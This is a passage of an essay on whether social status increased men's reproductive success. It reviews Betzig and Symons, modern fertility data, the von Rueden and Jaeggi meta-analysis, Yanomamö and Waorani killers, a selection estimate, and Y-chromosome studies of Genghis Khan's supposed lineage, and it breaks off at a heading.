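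But kings differ from other men in more than their freedom from constraints. A prince grows up among courtiers who flatter him and tutors who teach him how kings behave, and he may have to kill his brothers to take the throne. How he uses his power may reflect this upbringing, or the kind of man who wins a fight for the throne, more than what other men would do in his place.

Betzig reviewed *Vaulting Ambition* for the *Quarterly Review of Biology* in 1986, under the mocking title "Vaulting, leaping, skipping, and trudging ambition".

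### Replies from researchers who count children

In 1989 Betzig answered several critics in "Rethinking human ethology", but she did not defend the view that only the present matters. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had written that sociobiology is concerned with the genetic consequences of behaviour. Betzig objected that this leaves the history out of natural history, and Symons agreed with her. The biologist Randy Thornhill cited her paper alongside the claim that present differences in reproduction can suggest hypotheses about long-term evolution, though he denied that they are direct evidence of it. Tooby and Cosmides still listed the paper among works that emphasise the present, but added that nearly everyone in the field uses ideas from both sides.

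The title of Betzig's 1998 chapter, "Not whether to count babies, but which", implies that counting births is a sound method but that some counts are more useful than others. This distinction is sensible, because a birth in ancient Egypt, where contraception was unreliable, is better evidence of how power used to affect reproduction than a birth in modern Stockholm. By the same standard, a birth in a small group of foragers is better evidence than either, so Betzig's largest numbers, which come from kings, are not the best evidence.

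Tooby and Cosmides also help her case by conceding that if behaviour is adaptive, and not by coincidence, some adaptation must be responsible for it. Powerful men in Peru, China and West Africa all used their position to obtain women, and coincidence is a poor explanation for that. The pattern is therefore a reason to look for a shared mechanism, although it does not show what that mechanism is. Tooby and Cosmides compare such patterns to the matching coastlines on either side of the Atlantic, which people noticed long before plate tectonics explained them.

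Other researchers defend counting children as a way to explain differences in behaviour. *Behavioral and Other Human Ecologies* describes human behavioural ecology as an attempt to understand why behaviour varies within and between societies. Its practitioners assume that people evolved to respond to their circumstances in predictable ways. They might predict, for example, that men will have several wives where a few men can control the best land, and then test the prediction. Their working assumption, which Grafen named the "phenotypic gambit", is that they can set aside the details of genes and mental mechanisms when doing this.

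Symons admits that such research has sometimes improved on traditional social science, because it starts from more accurate assumptions about what people are like. But he objects that researchers explain away its failures too easily. Among the Efe, who forage in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, about half the men smoke tobacco or cannabis. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back for a twelve-hour supply. Heavy smokers own less than other men, and men who own less find it harder to get wives.

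A researcher who expects behaviour to be adaptive has to look for a hidden benefit of smoking. Symons can explain smoking without one, because the drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved before the Efe had them. Power in a large state could be similar. A liking for deference that was useful in a camp of thirty people might have no natural limit when millions of subjects defer, and the resulting behaviour could be adaptive, harmful or neither.

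### The low fertility of modern elites

If people strive to turn success into children, we would expect rich people in modern countries to have very large families. Symons stresses that they choose not to. Couples with ordinary incomes sometimes raise eight or ten children, so everybody knows it is possible, yet few people do it.

The demographer Daniel Vining had called this the "central theoretical problem" of human sociobiology in 1986. He reviewed evidence that in modern urban societies, people with more wealth, success or measured ability had fewer children. The main exceptions were generations who had their children between about 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining argued that sociobiologists had relied on these generations to support their theory, and that the generations before and after showed the opposite pattern.

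In 1993 Daniel Pérusse tried to defend the link between status and reproduction by measuring men's sexual behaviour separately from how many children they had. He surveyed men in Quebec and found no correlation between social status and number of children. He then used how often each man had intercourse, and with how many women, to estimate how many conceptions he might have caused without contraception. Higher-status men scored much higher on this measure. Status accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variance in potential conceptions in some groups of men, but less in the sample as a whole.

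A measure of this kind depends heavily on the number of partners. Suppose each act of intercourse has a 3 per cent chance of causing a conception. A man who has intercourse 100 times in a year with one woman has a 95 per cent chance of making her pregnant, but can cause only about one pregnancy. If he instead has intercourse ten times with each of ten women, he can expect about 2.6 conceptions, or 10 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A few men with many partners can therefore strongly affect the correlation.

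Pérusse's result is what an evolutionary psychologist would expect if men evolved to want sex and women to prefer successful men, and contraception then cut the link between sex and births. But the men reported their own sex lives, and those with high status may have exaggerated more. Confident men may also both earn more and attract more women. Betzig published a comment on the study called "Where are the bastards' daddies?" The question also applies to the count of births, because a man may not report children born outside his marriage, or even know about them.

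The result also does not show why men seek power. A man could seek promotion because he enjoys the work, and then have more partners because women like successful men. The correlation would be the same if he had sought promotion to dominate his colleagues.

### Income and childlessness among men

Later research has changed the picture Vining described. Von Rueden and Jaeggi report that in several studies of modern societies, wealthier men had modestly more children, largely because poorer men were more often childless. Such a difference can arise even if few rich men have big families. For example, if 15 per cent of rich men and 30 per cent of poor men never have children, and the fathers in both groups have 2.2 children on average, then rich men overall average about 1.9 children and poor men about 1.5.

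| Group | Childless | Children per father | Children per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich men | 15 per cent | 2.2 | 1.87 |
| Poor men | 30 per cent | 2.2 | 1.54 |

The rich men in this example have about a fifth more children than the poor men, but a researcher who studied only fathers would find no difference, because rich and poor fathers have families of the same size.

In 2008, Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet found that among British people born in one week of March 1958, men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because men with low incomes were more likely to have none. Women with higher incomes had fewer children. They also compared Britain with other societies and found that the advantage of wealthy men was weakest in industrial countries and strongest in subsistence societies with a lot of polygyny.

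In a 2023 paper, Martin Kolk used Swedish registers to add up people's incomes over most of their adult lives, which avoids classing students and men between jobs as poor. Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children across all the generations born between 1940 and 1970. Among women, the relationship was negative in the older generations and became positive in the younger ones.

These studies weaken Vining's objection, at least for men's income. They do not necessarily contradict his evidence, because he combined several measures of success, and education or test scores may have different effects from income. The association with income may arise because women prefer men who earn more, because employers favour married men, or because poor health leaves some men both poor and single. Income is also a weak measure of power, since a dentist may earn more than a mayor but has authority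 only within his own practice.

### What would count against each side

Behavioural ecologists can explain small families as an investment. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that parents may have fewer children where a child's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth. A couple with one estate might do better to leave it whole to one son than to divide it among six. Von Rueden and Jaeggi add that people at the very top may escape this trade-off, which would explain why an emperor could have hundreds of children while a prosperous landowner had three.

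In its strongest form, this explanation implies that small families eventually leave more descendants. Anna Goodman and colleagues tested that prediction in 2012 with records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. When people of high social position had few children, their descendants were more successful over four generations, by measures such as education and income. But those descendants did not have more children to make up for the small families, so the parents ended up with fewer descendants.

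That is strong evidence that modern people do not maximise their descendants by limiting their families. People may still have evolved to care about their children's standing because high standing once led to more grandchildren. A behavioural ecologist who makes this weaker claim is explaining present behaviour by past conditions, much as Symons recommends.

Evolutionary psychologists can explain low fertility more easily, since they never expected people to maximise births. But a theory that fits both large and small families gains no support from either. They can make it testable only by specifying a mechanism. For example, if men evolved to want sex with many women, powerful men should seek more partners even when they use contraception. A society in which they consistently did not would count against the hypothesis. Evidence for a general drive to reproduce would count against Symons's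 whole approach. One example would be rich men competing to donate sperm, which would give them many children with almost no effort or expense.

Betzig's claim would be in doubt if researchers found instead that, in societies without reliable contraception, powerful men who faced no effective resistance regularly had no more sexual partners or children than their subjects. Modern birth rates cannot test this because contraception has separated sex from reproduction. The better test is to compare the families of high-ranking men with those of their neighbours in small societies where people do little to limit births.

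## Whether status raised men's fertility enough to shape the mind

Von Rueden and Jaeggi found 46 studies of men's status and reproductive success, covering 33 nonindustrial societies. Together the studies report 288 associations between a measure of one and a measure of the other.

The two researchers wanted to test what they call the egalitarianism hypothesis. Foragers limit how far one man can rise above the others, so status may have made little difference to a man's number of children until farming began. Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli report in *Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* that there is almost no sustained evidence of social stratification before about 12,000 years ago, although people with our evolved abilities had existed for hundreds of thousands of years. If status brought men few extra children over that time, selection would have only weakly favored a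 desire for it. The hypothesis therefore predicts a weak association between status and number of children among foragers and a much stronger one among farmers and herders.

### The average effect of status

The 46 studies measured status in four ways: physical strength or fighting record, hunting skill, wealth, and political influence. Only political influence comes close to measuring status itself. Strong men and good hunters often gain status, but not always.

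The average correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31). A correlation of 0 would mean that a man's status and his number of children were unrelated, and a correlation of 1 would mean that status predicted the number perfectly. At 0.19, about 56 of every 100 men in the upper half of a community by status would also be in the upper half by number of children, compared with 50 at a correlation of 0. The true average may be somewhat higher, because von Rueden and Jaeggi usually entered a zero when an older study reported a result only as "not significant". They found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

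For comparison, they averaged 53 results on rank and mating success among males of other primate species and got 0.80. Their abstract presents both averages as ordinary correlations, but their main text gives them as Fisher's z, a scale on which 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. The human figure is nearly the same on both scales. At a correlation of 0.66, about 73 of every 100 males in the upper half by rank would also be in the upper half by mating success.

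The gap remains when only mating success is compared, which is all the primate figure covers, because human results on that measure are about as low as the human average across several measures. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that men gain less from rank because people depend on one another for food and join forces against bullies, and because women may have more choice of partner.

The table shows the average effect for each way of living.

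| Way of living | Number of results | Average effect | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 64 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Gardening (horticulture) | 108 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Farming | 101 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Herding | 15 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 |

The averages for foragers, gardeners and farmers are nearly the same. The herders' average is higher, but it comes from only 15 results and does not differ significantly from the others. This counts against the egalitarianism hypothesis, because higher-status men tended to have more children among foragers too. Selection for traits that help men gain status, including the desire for it, could have begun long before farming.

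However, the intervals are wide enough that the data would also fit a true effect of 0.10 among foragers and 0.25 among farmers. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a very large change with farming than against a moderate one.

The type of status made no significant difference either. In the researchers' final model, strength, hunting skill, wealth and influence all predict surviving children in polygynous societies with an effect of 0.30. The final model is an average of many models, which exaggerates this agreement because most of the weight goes to models that ignore the type of status. Knowing the type of status did not improve the predictions much, but the four effects may still differ.

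### What the averages leave out

Status may have raised men's fertility more among ancient foragers than among modern ones. If farmers and states pushed foragers onto poor land, modern foragers may be more equal than their ancestors were. Von Rueden and Jaeggi add that some foragers and gardeners in the sample are monogamous partly because of contact with Christianity, which would also weaken the effect of status on fertility.

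Egalitarian foragers still care about status. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, argue that foragers stay relatively equal partly out of self-interest, including concern about their own standing. A man who mocks a boastful hunter may be protecting his own position. Foragers can also gain wives without being rich. *Polygyny without wealth* found that among the BaYaka of central Africa, popularity in gift-giving games predicted which men had several wives.

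The averages also include few kings or great nobles, because these men rarely appear in surveys of ordinary villages. Von Rueden and Jaeggi excluded two studies that compared ranks only within the nobility. Farming could therefore have allowed a few men to have enormous families without changing the correlation in ordinary villages.

Status also affected some parts of reproduction more than others. In the table, a positive number means status helped. "Wife quality" is von Rueden and Jaeggi's term for measures such as a wife's youth, her productivity and the time between her births.

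| Measure of reproductive success | Polygynous societies | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Wife quality | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Survival of children | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The number of surviving children is the closest of these measures to what selection acts on. The effect of status on this number was about a third smaller under monogamy but still present, so status can affect reproduction even in societies without harems.

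High-status men had more children mainly because more were born to them, and only slightly because fewer of those children died. Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude that the traits behind status evolved more to win mates than to care for children. But a father can do little about malaria or a difficult birth, so a weak effect on survival does not prove that men seek status only for mating. A father's allies may also help his grown children gain status, which infant mortality would not measure.

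In his commentary, Smith called the study important evidence on the evolutionary significance of status. He also noted that evolutionary researchers have studied dominance for longer in animals than in people. The human studies are few for so broad a conclusion, and a correlation between status and number of children can arise in several ways.

### How Tsimane men gain from status

In the Tsimane study, von Rueden, Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan tried to find out how status leads to children. Their first subjects were 57 men, according to *Status determinants, social incongruity and economic transition*. Other men judged how much respect and influence each man had, how often he got his way in a group and whether he would win a fight.

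*The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that strong fighters and influential men both had more children within marriage and more extramarital affairs than their peers. Both had allies they could count on and rivals who gave way to them, but neither received more food from others than their peers did.

The clearest difference between influential men and strong fighters was that influential men married women who had their first child at a younger age. This seemed to be the most important way that status led to more children. In *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility*, von Rueden told Estrada (2010) that the other important way was having more allies and partners to work with.

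Tsimane men earn influence by leading, speaking well, hunting and, more recently, dealing with the market and the town. A man could therefore have more surviving children by being useful to his neighbours, without taking from them by force. This supports the claim that selection could favour a wish for status, but gives much less support to Betzig's idea that men had more children by exploiting others.

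With only 57 men, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually fail to detect an effect as small as the worldwide average. The community also had fairly close ties to the market, and Von Rueden and Jaeggi report that whether influential Tsimane men have more children depends on how far their village is from the market town.

Good health may also explain part of the result, since high-status Tsimane men had less of the stress hormone cortisol and fewer respiratory illnesses. But respect may itself protect a man's health.

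### Killers among the Yanomamö and the Waorani

Violence is a harder test for the idea that dominance increases men's reproductive success, because a man who attacks others may be killed. The best-known evidence comes from the Yanomamö of Venezuela and Brazil. Chagnon's *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* covers twelve villages with 1,394 inhabitants, where violence caused about 30 per cent of deaths among adult men.

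A Yanomamö man who kills someone must go through a purification ritual, and people then call him *unokai*. His neighbours know who his victims were, so Chagnon could count killers without seeing any killings. Of the men aged 25 or older, 44 per cent were *unokai*. The table compares them with other men.

| Age | Killers: children (wives) | Other men: children (wives) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 24 | 1.00 (0.80) | 0.18 (0.13) |
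| 25 to 30 | 1.57 (0.93) | 0.86 (0.53) |
| 31 to 40 | 2.83 (1.14) | 2.02 (0.97) |
| Over 40 | 6.99 (2.09) | 4.19 (1.17) |
| All | 4.91 (1.63) | 1.59 (0.63) |

Overall, killers had three times as many children as other men, but much of this difference comes from age. More than half of the killers were over 40, compared with about a fifth of the other men. If the other men had been as old as the killers, they would have averaged about 3.0 children instead of 1.59. Killers would still have had about 60 per cent more children.

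Age may explain some of the remaining difference too. The Yanomamö did not record birthdays, so Chagnon estimated everyone's age, and among the men over 40, the killers may have been older on average than the others. The table also counts some children who had died, so it measures births more than surviving offspring.

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued that killers are more likely to be older and to be headmen, who usually have more wives and children. All the headmen in Chagnon's study had killed. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* argues that leaving headmen out when comparing killers with other men would introduce a bias of its own. If killing helps a man become headman, and headmen get more wives, then leaving them out removes part of the effect that Chagnon wanted to measure.

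It is unclear whether killing does help. Chagnon wrote that the leader of the largest descent group always becomes headman, which suggests that relatives matter a great deal. Yet the three largest descent groups contained 49.4 per cent of the population and 48.9 per cent of the killers, so they did not produce more than their share.

Albert questioned in *On Yanomami Warfare* whether *unokai* were killers in the ordinary sense. Raiders may shoot arrows into a victim who is already dying or dead, and all of them then go through the ritual. In Chagnon's data, fifteen men became *unokai* for the same victim. Albert also pointed out that the Yanomamö admire men with a reputation for fierceness, and that going through the ritual once does not earn a man that reputation. Sixty per cent of Chagnon's *unokai* had taken part in only one killing, and 21 per cent in three or more. If prestige explains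 the extra wives, Chagnon should have compared the few famous warriors with everyone else.

It is also unclear whether killers captured many wives. The anthropologist Jacques Lizot, who worked nearby, found that fewer than 2 per cent of wives had been abducted from other villages. Chagnon later gave a preliminary figure of 17 per cent for his own area, but said that most abductions did not result from raids. He had also proposed that killers were more attractive as husbands in arranged marriages. That explanation fits the low number of captives better, though Albert found the evidence for it thin.

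The most serious problem is that the table includes only men who were still alive. If two in five men who tried to become killers died childless, and all the other men lived past 40, the would-be killers would average about 4.2 children, the same as everyone else, even though the surviving killers averaged seven. Only a very high death rate among would-be killers would cancel the whole advantage, but a lower rate could remove much of it.

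Chagnon doubted this possibility because most of the male victims in a group of recent killings were under 30 and probably not yet *unokai*. But a young man who dies on his first raid never becomes *unokai*, so his death is counted among the men who are not *unokai*. Albert added that enemies prefer to take revenge on men who have killed. To settle the question, a researcher would need to follow young men from before their first raid until they died.

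The study of the Waorani of Ecuador came closer to doing this. For *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador*, Beckerman, Erickson and colleagues (2009) interviewed 121 elders of both sexes about raids that they and their relatives had joined, so that the study could include men who had since died. The researchers suggest that the Waorani may have had the highest homicide rate of any society known to anthropology. Only about 500 Waorani were alive when outsiders first made peaceful contact in 1958.

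The Waorani results were nearly the reverse of Chagnon's. Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl* reports that the more aggressive men did not have more wives or children, and that fewer of their children survived to reproductive age. Beckerman and his colleagues suggest that Yanomamö wars had peaceful periods in which warriors could marry and raise children, while the Waorani might start killing again over grievances from their grandparents' time. The Yanomamö population had grown for two centuries, while the Waorani were killing one another off.

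The Waorani team later raised doubts about its own result. SAR's *Waorani Warfare*, an account of a seminar the team held in 2011, reports that anthropologist Kristen Hawkes noticed that two men had killed far more people than any of the other 93 warriors in the data. *When cooperation begets cooperation* says that these two joined or provoked the vast majority of raids before their enemies killed them in revenge. Two outliers this extreme can strongly affect a correlation in such a small sample.

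The team also measured aggression only by how many raids a man joined. In 2003 and 2004 it began collecting the Waorani's own judgements of how fierce the warriors were, but these were too incomplete for statistical analysis. It also left out raids on outsiders, which may have been 20 to 25 per cent of all raids. These raids were especially dangerous because outsiders often had guns, so including them might make the aggressive men look even less successful.

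Neither study settles whether violence generally brought men more children. Together they suggest that the answer depends on how often enemies take revenge and whether a man lives long enough to benefit. If so, selection would be more likely to favour men who could judge when fighting was worth the risk than men who fought whenever they could.

### How far a small advantage can go

A correlation as small as 0.19 can matter because selection acts in every generation. Geneticists calculate a trait's change in one generation by multiplying its heritability by its covariance with relative fitness.

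Heritability here is the share of variation in a trait between people that comes from genetic effects that parents pass on to their children. Relative fitness is a person's number of surviving children divided by the average. If men average four surviving children, a man with six has a relative fitness of 1.5. Covariance measures how strongly the trait and relative fitness rise together. If we measure the trait in standard deviations, the covariance equals their correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of relative fitness.

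No one has measured all of these quantities for the desire for status in ancestral people, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose heritability is 0.3, the correlation is 0.19, and the standard deviation of relative fitness is 0.63. The last figure is about right if men average four surviving children with a standard deviation of 2.5.

1. The covariance is 0.19 × 0.63, or about 0.12. If we average the trait over fathers and count each father once per child, the result is 0.12 standard deviations higher than the average for all men.
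2. Children inherit only part of this difference. Multiplying by a heritability of 0.3 leaves about 0.036.
3. If selection acts only on men, mothers contribute no change, so we halve the result to about 0.018.
4. Over 400 generations, roughly the time since farming began, the total is about 7.2 standard deviations.

A change this large is implausible. Men's height has a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so a change of the same number of standard deviations would make the average man half a metre taller.

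The calculation's main error is to treat status as if it were the motive to seek status. A man can have high status because he is tall or has many brothers, without caring much about it. Suppose the motive correlates with status at only 0.2 and affects reproduction only through status. Its correlation with relative fitness is then 0.2 × 0.19, or 0.038, and the total change falls to about 1.4 standard deviations. The average man today would want status more than about 92 per cent of men did 400 generations ago.

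| Heritability of the motive | Correlation of motive with status | Change in 400 generations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 (motive and status are the same) | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Selection on status was probably about as strong in ordinary forager camps as in ordinary farming villages. Under the formula, selection is stronger when status correlates more closely with men's reproductive success or when men reproduce more unequally. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that the correlation varied little with how people made a living, and Ross and colleagues found the same for reproductive inequality.

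If so, 400 generations is only a fraction of the time available. But the motive need not have kept growing at the same rate. Stronger motives usually have greater drawbacks. A man who always has to win makes enemies, and at some point more ambition would bring him fewer children. Selection would then keep the motive near that level.

The estimate could also be too high because it assumes that heritability stays constant and that ambition itself leads men to have more children. Heritability may fall as selection uses up genetic differences. And if well-fed boys grow up to be both more ambitious and more fertile, ambition will be correlated with number of children even though the genes for it give no advantage. Biologists have often measured selection on heritable traits in wild animals and then found that the traits did not change as the formula predicts.

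Still, the calculation answers the objection that the advantage was too small to matter. With these numbers, a correlation of less than 0.03 between the motive and surviving children would shift the motive by one standard deviation in 400 generations. The direction of the change is less certain. If foragers killed or drove out domineering men, as Boehm describes, the correlation for a domineering motive might have been −0.03, and the same formula would predict an equally large decline.

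### From genes to motive to status

To complete the argument, researchers would have to show that men differ in the motive partly because of their genes, that men with a stronger motive gain more status, and that this status brings them more children. The studies in von Rueden and Jaeggi's collection concern only the effect of status on how many children men have. They measured men's strength, skill, wealth or influence, and we cannot infer from these measures how much the men wanted those things.

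Men who want status do not always get it. Von Rueden told Estrada that people cannot easily change their status, because some are born with a larger body, more relatives or a more persuasive personality. *Dominance in humans* describes models of group-living animals in which rank can depend on fights, on visible signs of condition or on a convention such as age or inherited position. The chiefs of Ifaluk inherited their rank through their mothers' families, so an ambitious commoner could do little to become one. Where ambition has little effect on rank, selection on ambition is weak even if chiefs have many children.

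There is better evidence that personality in general is partly heritable. Twin studies in modern countries usually attribute between a third and a half of the differences in personality traits to genes, so a heritability of 0.3 is a reasonable guess for the desire for status. But heritability depends on the population, and can be different where everyone grows up in a camp of thirty people. A high value today also would not show that selection favoured the trait in the past.

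A motive can also seem heritable because it responds to another trait that is heritable. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that people may have evolved to adjust their behaviour to qualities such as strength and intelligence. If every boy were born with the same rule, to compete for status if he usually wins and to avoid competition if he usually loses, strong boys would become ambitious men. Since strength is partly heritable, their sons would tend to be ambitious too, although nobody had inherited a stronger desire for status. The rule could still be an adaptation, but comparing ambitious men with others would not show how it evolved.

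*Androgen Receptor Gene Polymorphism, Aggression, and Reproduction in Tanzanian Foragers and Pastoralists* comes closest to connecting genes, motives and children. The study compared variation in a gene that affects how the body responds to male hormones with how aggressive Hadza foragers and Datoga herders considered themselves and how many children they reported. According to the study, its results agree with other evidence that selection favours more masculine men even among the relatively egalitarian Hadza.

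This is suggestive, but aggression is not the same as a desire for status, and findings that link single genes to behaviour have often failed to hold up in larger samples. Hadza and Datoga men may also describe themselves differently, because their societies' attitudes to aggression differ. Some of the children counted as the men's may have had other fathers. Women's preferences do not clearly favour aggressive men either. Many Datoga women said they would rather not marry a tall, large man, because he might be dangerously violent, and only 2 per cent of Hadza women listed a large body as attractive.

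A better study would measure young men's desire for status, then record the rank they reach and how many of their children survive. It would have to take place in a society with little contraception and include enough relatives to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. To detect a correlation of 0.03 reliably, researchers would need close to 10,000 men, which is more than the population of many foraging societies.

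## What Y chromosomes show about prolific rulers

Chroniclers who counted a king's sons rarely recorded how many sons those sons had. Geneticists have tried to fill this gap with DNA from living men. If a ruler and his heirs had far more sons than other men for several centuries, many men today should carry that ruler's Y chromosome.

### How a Y chromosome records descent

Most chromosomes come in pairs, and a parent mixes the two copies before passing one on. A man has only one Y chromosome, and his sons inherit nearly all of it unmixed. As Science News' *Genghis Khan's Legacy?* explains, the Y chromosome is therefore a largely undisturbed record of past mutations. Men who descend from the same man through an unbroken line of fathers form a male lineage, and they all carry versions of his Y chromosome.

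Geneticists use two kinds of mutation to tell versions of the Y chromosome apart. A change to a single letter of DNA is so rare at any one place that men who share it almost certainly inherited it from the same ancestor. Repeat markers are places where a short sequence occurs several times in a row, and a son occasionally has one repeat more or fewer than his father. These markers change often enough to distinguish recent relatives, but men from different branches can have the same number of repeats by coincidence.

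Researchers date a lineage by estimating the founder's Y-chromosome pattern, counting the average number of mutations that separate living men from it, and dividing by the number expected per generation. In *The medieval Mongolian roots of Y-chromosomal lineages from South Kazakhstan*, Zhabagin, Sabitov and colleagues (2020) used 15 repeat markers and assumed that each mutates 0.0021 times per generation, which gives 0.0315 mutations per generation in total. If living men differ from the founder by 1.6 mutations on average, he lived about 51 generations ago, or about 1,500 years if a generation lasts 30 years.

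The founder's estimated date depends heavily on the mutation rate. Wang and Li (2013), in *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes*, note that researchers use two rates for repeat markers and that the choice can change a date almost threefold. At the slower rate of 0.00069 per marker every 25 years, the same 1.6 mutations would date the founder to about 3,900 years ago. Wang and Li therefore treat such dates only as a rough guide.

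The pattern of branches also shows how fast a lineage grew. In a slowly growing lineage, most branches die out, and those that survive began many generations apart. If a lineage grows very fast, many branches from the same few generations survive, and a diagram of them looks like a star.

### The claim about Genghis Khan

Zerjal, Xue and colleagues (2003), in *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols*, found such a star. They examined the Y chromosomes of 2,123 Asian men. Most had a unique pattern, but about 8 per cent of men in a region stretching from northeast China to Uzbekistan had identical or closely related patterns, which the researchers named the star cluster. The cluster occurred in 16 populations, so an event in just one of them could not explain it. If the sample was representative, about 16 million living men belonged to the cluster, or one in 200 men worldwide.

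Two dating methods put the common ancestor at about 1,000 and 860 years ago, with margins of error that together span about 590 to 1,300 years. He probably lived in Mongolia, where the cluster was most varied. To become so common in about 34 generations, the lineage had to increase its share of men by 36% per generation. Zerjal and colleagues compared this growth with the spread of dark moths in sooty nineteenth-century England, one of the fastest recorded cases of natural selection.

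They calculated that the odds of this happening by chance were below one in 10²³⁷. Even if mutations were ten times rarer than they assumed, the odds would still be below one in ten billion. The Y chromosome has few genes, and most of them have specialised functions, so a biological advantage also seemed unlikely. The researchers proposed instead that sons had inherited a social position that helped them have more sons of their own.

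Genghis Khan, who died in 1227, and his male relatives fitted this explanation. They had many children and often slaughtered the people they conquered, and their male-line descendants ruled parts of Asia for centuries. The cluster's range closely matched the boundary of his empire when he died. The only population outside that boundary with the cluster was the Hazaras of Pakistan. Many of them carried it, and many claim to descend from him.

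The evidence from the Hazaras is weaker than it seems, because people with Mongol ancestry would often carry any Y chromosome that was common among Mongol soldiers, whether or not Genghis had it. The map has the same problem, because his soldiers went throughout his empire. Zerjal and colleagues considered whether many Mongols had carried the cluster, but thought this hard to reconcile with the great variety of Y chromosomes among Mongolians today.

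### An older lineage with many branches

In 2018 Lan-Hai Wei and colleagues revised this account using a sample of more than 18,000 men, including many with long Y-chromosome sequences. According to Hawks's *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde*, the team dated the cluster's common ancestor to about 2,500 years ago, some 1,700 years before Genghis. They agreed that the Mongol conquests had spread the cluster across Asia, but attributed the spread to ordinary Mongols who already carried it.

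Zhabagin and colleagues help explain why the dates differ. They estimated the cluster's age at about 1,500 years from repeat markers, but about 2,600 years from single-letter changes in 17 sequenced Y chromosomes. Men on different branches can have the same repeats, which hides some of the mutations that separate them and makes their common ancestor seem too recent. The sequencing date is therefore more convincing, although it still depends on an assumed mutation rate.

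Evidence from graves also suggests that related Y chromosomes were common among Mongols. *A Dynamic 6,000-Year Genetic History of Eurasia's Eastern Steppe* reports that 12 of 38 men from the Mongol period belonged to C2b, the wider group that includes the star cluster. Some of the 12 may have belonged to other branches of C2b and not carried the star cluster itself. Even if all 12 carried it, about two-thirds of the men had other Y chromosomes, which is consistent with the variety that Zerjal and colleagues found in living Mongolians.

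An early origin for the whole cluster does not rule out rapid growth in Genghis's time. Zhabagin and colleagues found three branches, common in different Kazakh clans, that each began to grow about 700 to 750 years ago, during or soon after the conquests. According to tradition, nine clans of the Uissun tribe descend from one man, Maiky-biy, who led part of the Mongol army's western territory under Genghis's grandson Batu. The genetic evidence points to at least three founders. Maiky-biy may have been one of them, but the dates are not exact enough to identify him.

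### Three men from Golden Horde tombs

Nobody knows where Genghis's body is, so his Y chromosome can't be tested directly. In *Genomes of the Golden Horde elites*, Askapuli, Kanzawa-Kiriyama and colleagues (2026) instead tested the remains of three men and a woman from four mausoleums in Kazakhstan. The Golden Horde was the northwestern part of the Mongol Empire, ruled by descendants of Genghis's eldest son, Jochi. Local tradition holds that one of the tombs is Jochi's.

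The man in the supposed tomb of Jochi cannot be Jochi, who died in about 1227, because radiocarbon dates show that the man was alive after about 1286. A second man and the woman lived at roughly the same time as the first man, and a third man dated from the eighteenth century. The woman is traditionally said to be Jochi's daughter, but she was not the daughter of the man in his supposed tomb.

All three men belonged to the star cluster and were related through their fathers. Hawks, who co-wrote the paper, reports that two of them seem to have been ancestor and descendant, five or six generations apart. This is hard to reconcile with the radiocarbon dates, which are at least ten generations apart if a generation lasts 30 years. The genomes show signs of marriages between cousins, which may have made distant relatives look more closely related than they were.

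The men's branch of the cluster is less common today than its largest branch, according to UW–Madison's *DNA analysis provides insight into Mongol Empire's genetics*. Smithsonian magazine's *Are 1 in 200 Men Alive Today Really Related to Genghis Khan?* reports Askapuli saying the cluster had "already diversified" by Genghis's time. So even if Genghis belonged to the cluster, most of the 16 million men may descend from his distant cousins.

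Live Science's *Far fewer people are related to Genghis Khan than previously assumed* concluded from the rare branch that Genghis Khan has fewer descendants than researchers had thought. This would follow only if the men in the tombs carried his Y chromosome, but nobody has identified any of them as his descendant, and they may have been high officials from other families. The headline's claim about relatedness also does not follow from Y chromosomes, which trace only descent from father to son. A person can descend from Genghis through a line that includes women without carrying his Y chromosome.

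Even DNA from a proven male-line descendant of Jochi might not identify Genghis Khan's Y chromosome, because Genghis may not have been Jochi's father. *Genghis Khan, the Golden Horde and an 842-year-old paternity test* recounts that the Merkid tribe kidnapped Genghis's wife Börte, who was heavily pregnant with Jochi when Genghis's forces freed her. Genghis reputedly accepted Jochi as his son, but Jochi's brother Chagatai did not. A convincing test would therefore need male-line descendants of at least two of Genghis's sons.

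Other researchers have proposed different lineages for Genghis. Lkhagvasuren, Shin and colleagues (2016), in *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family*, studied rich Mongolian graves from about 1130 to 1250, some with gold rings showing a falcon, a symbol of Genghis's clan. The men carried R1b, a group most common in western Eurasia, and the researchers proposed that Genghis did too. In *Y-chromosomal analysis of clan structure of Kalmyks*, men who may descend from Genghis's brother carried another lineage. Zhabagin, Bukayev and colleagues (2024), in *Y-Chromosomal insights into the paternal genealogy of the Kerey tribe*, report a branch outside the star cluster in the Töre, the Kazakh clan that traditionally claims descent from Genghis.

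At most one of these lineages can be his. The others must belong to men with mistaken family traditions, an adopted or illegitimate ancestor, or no connection to him.

### How many sons the lineage needed

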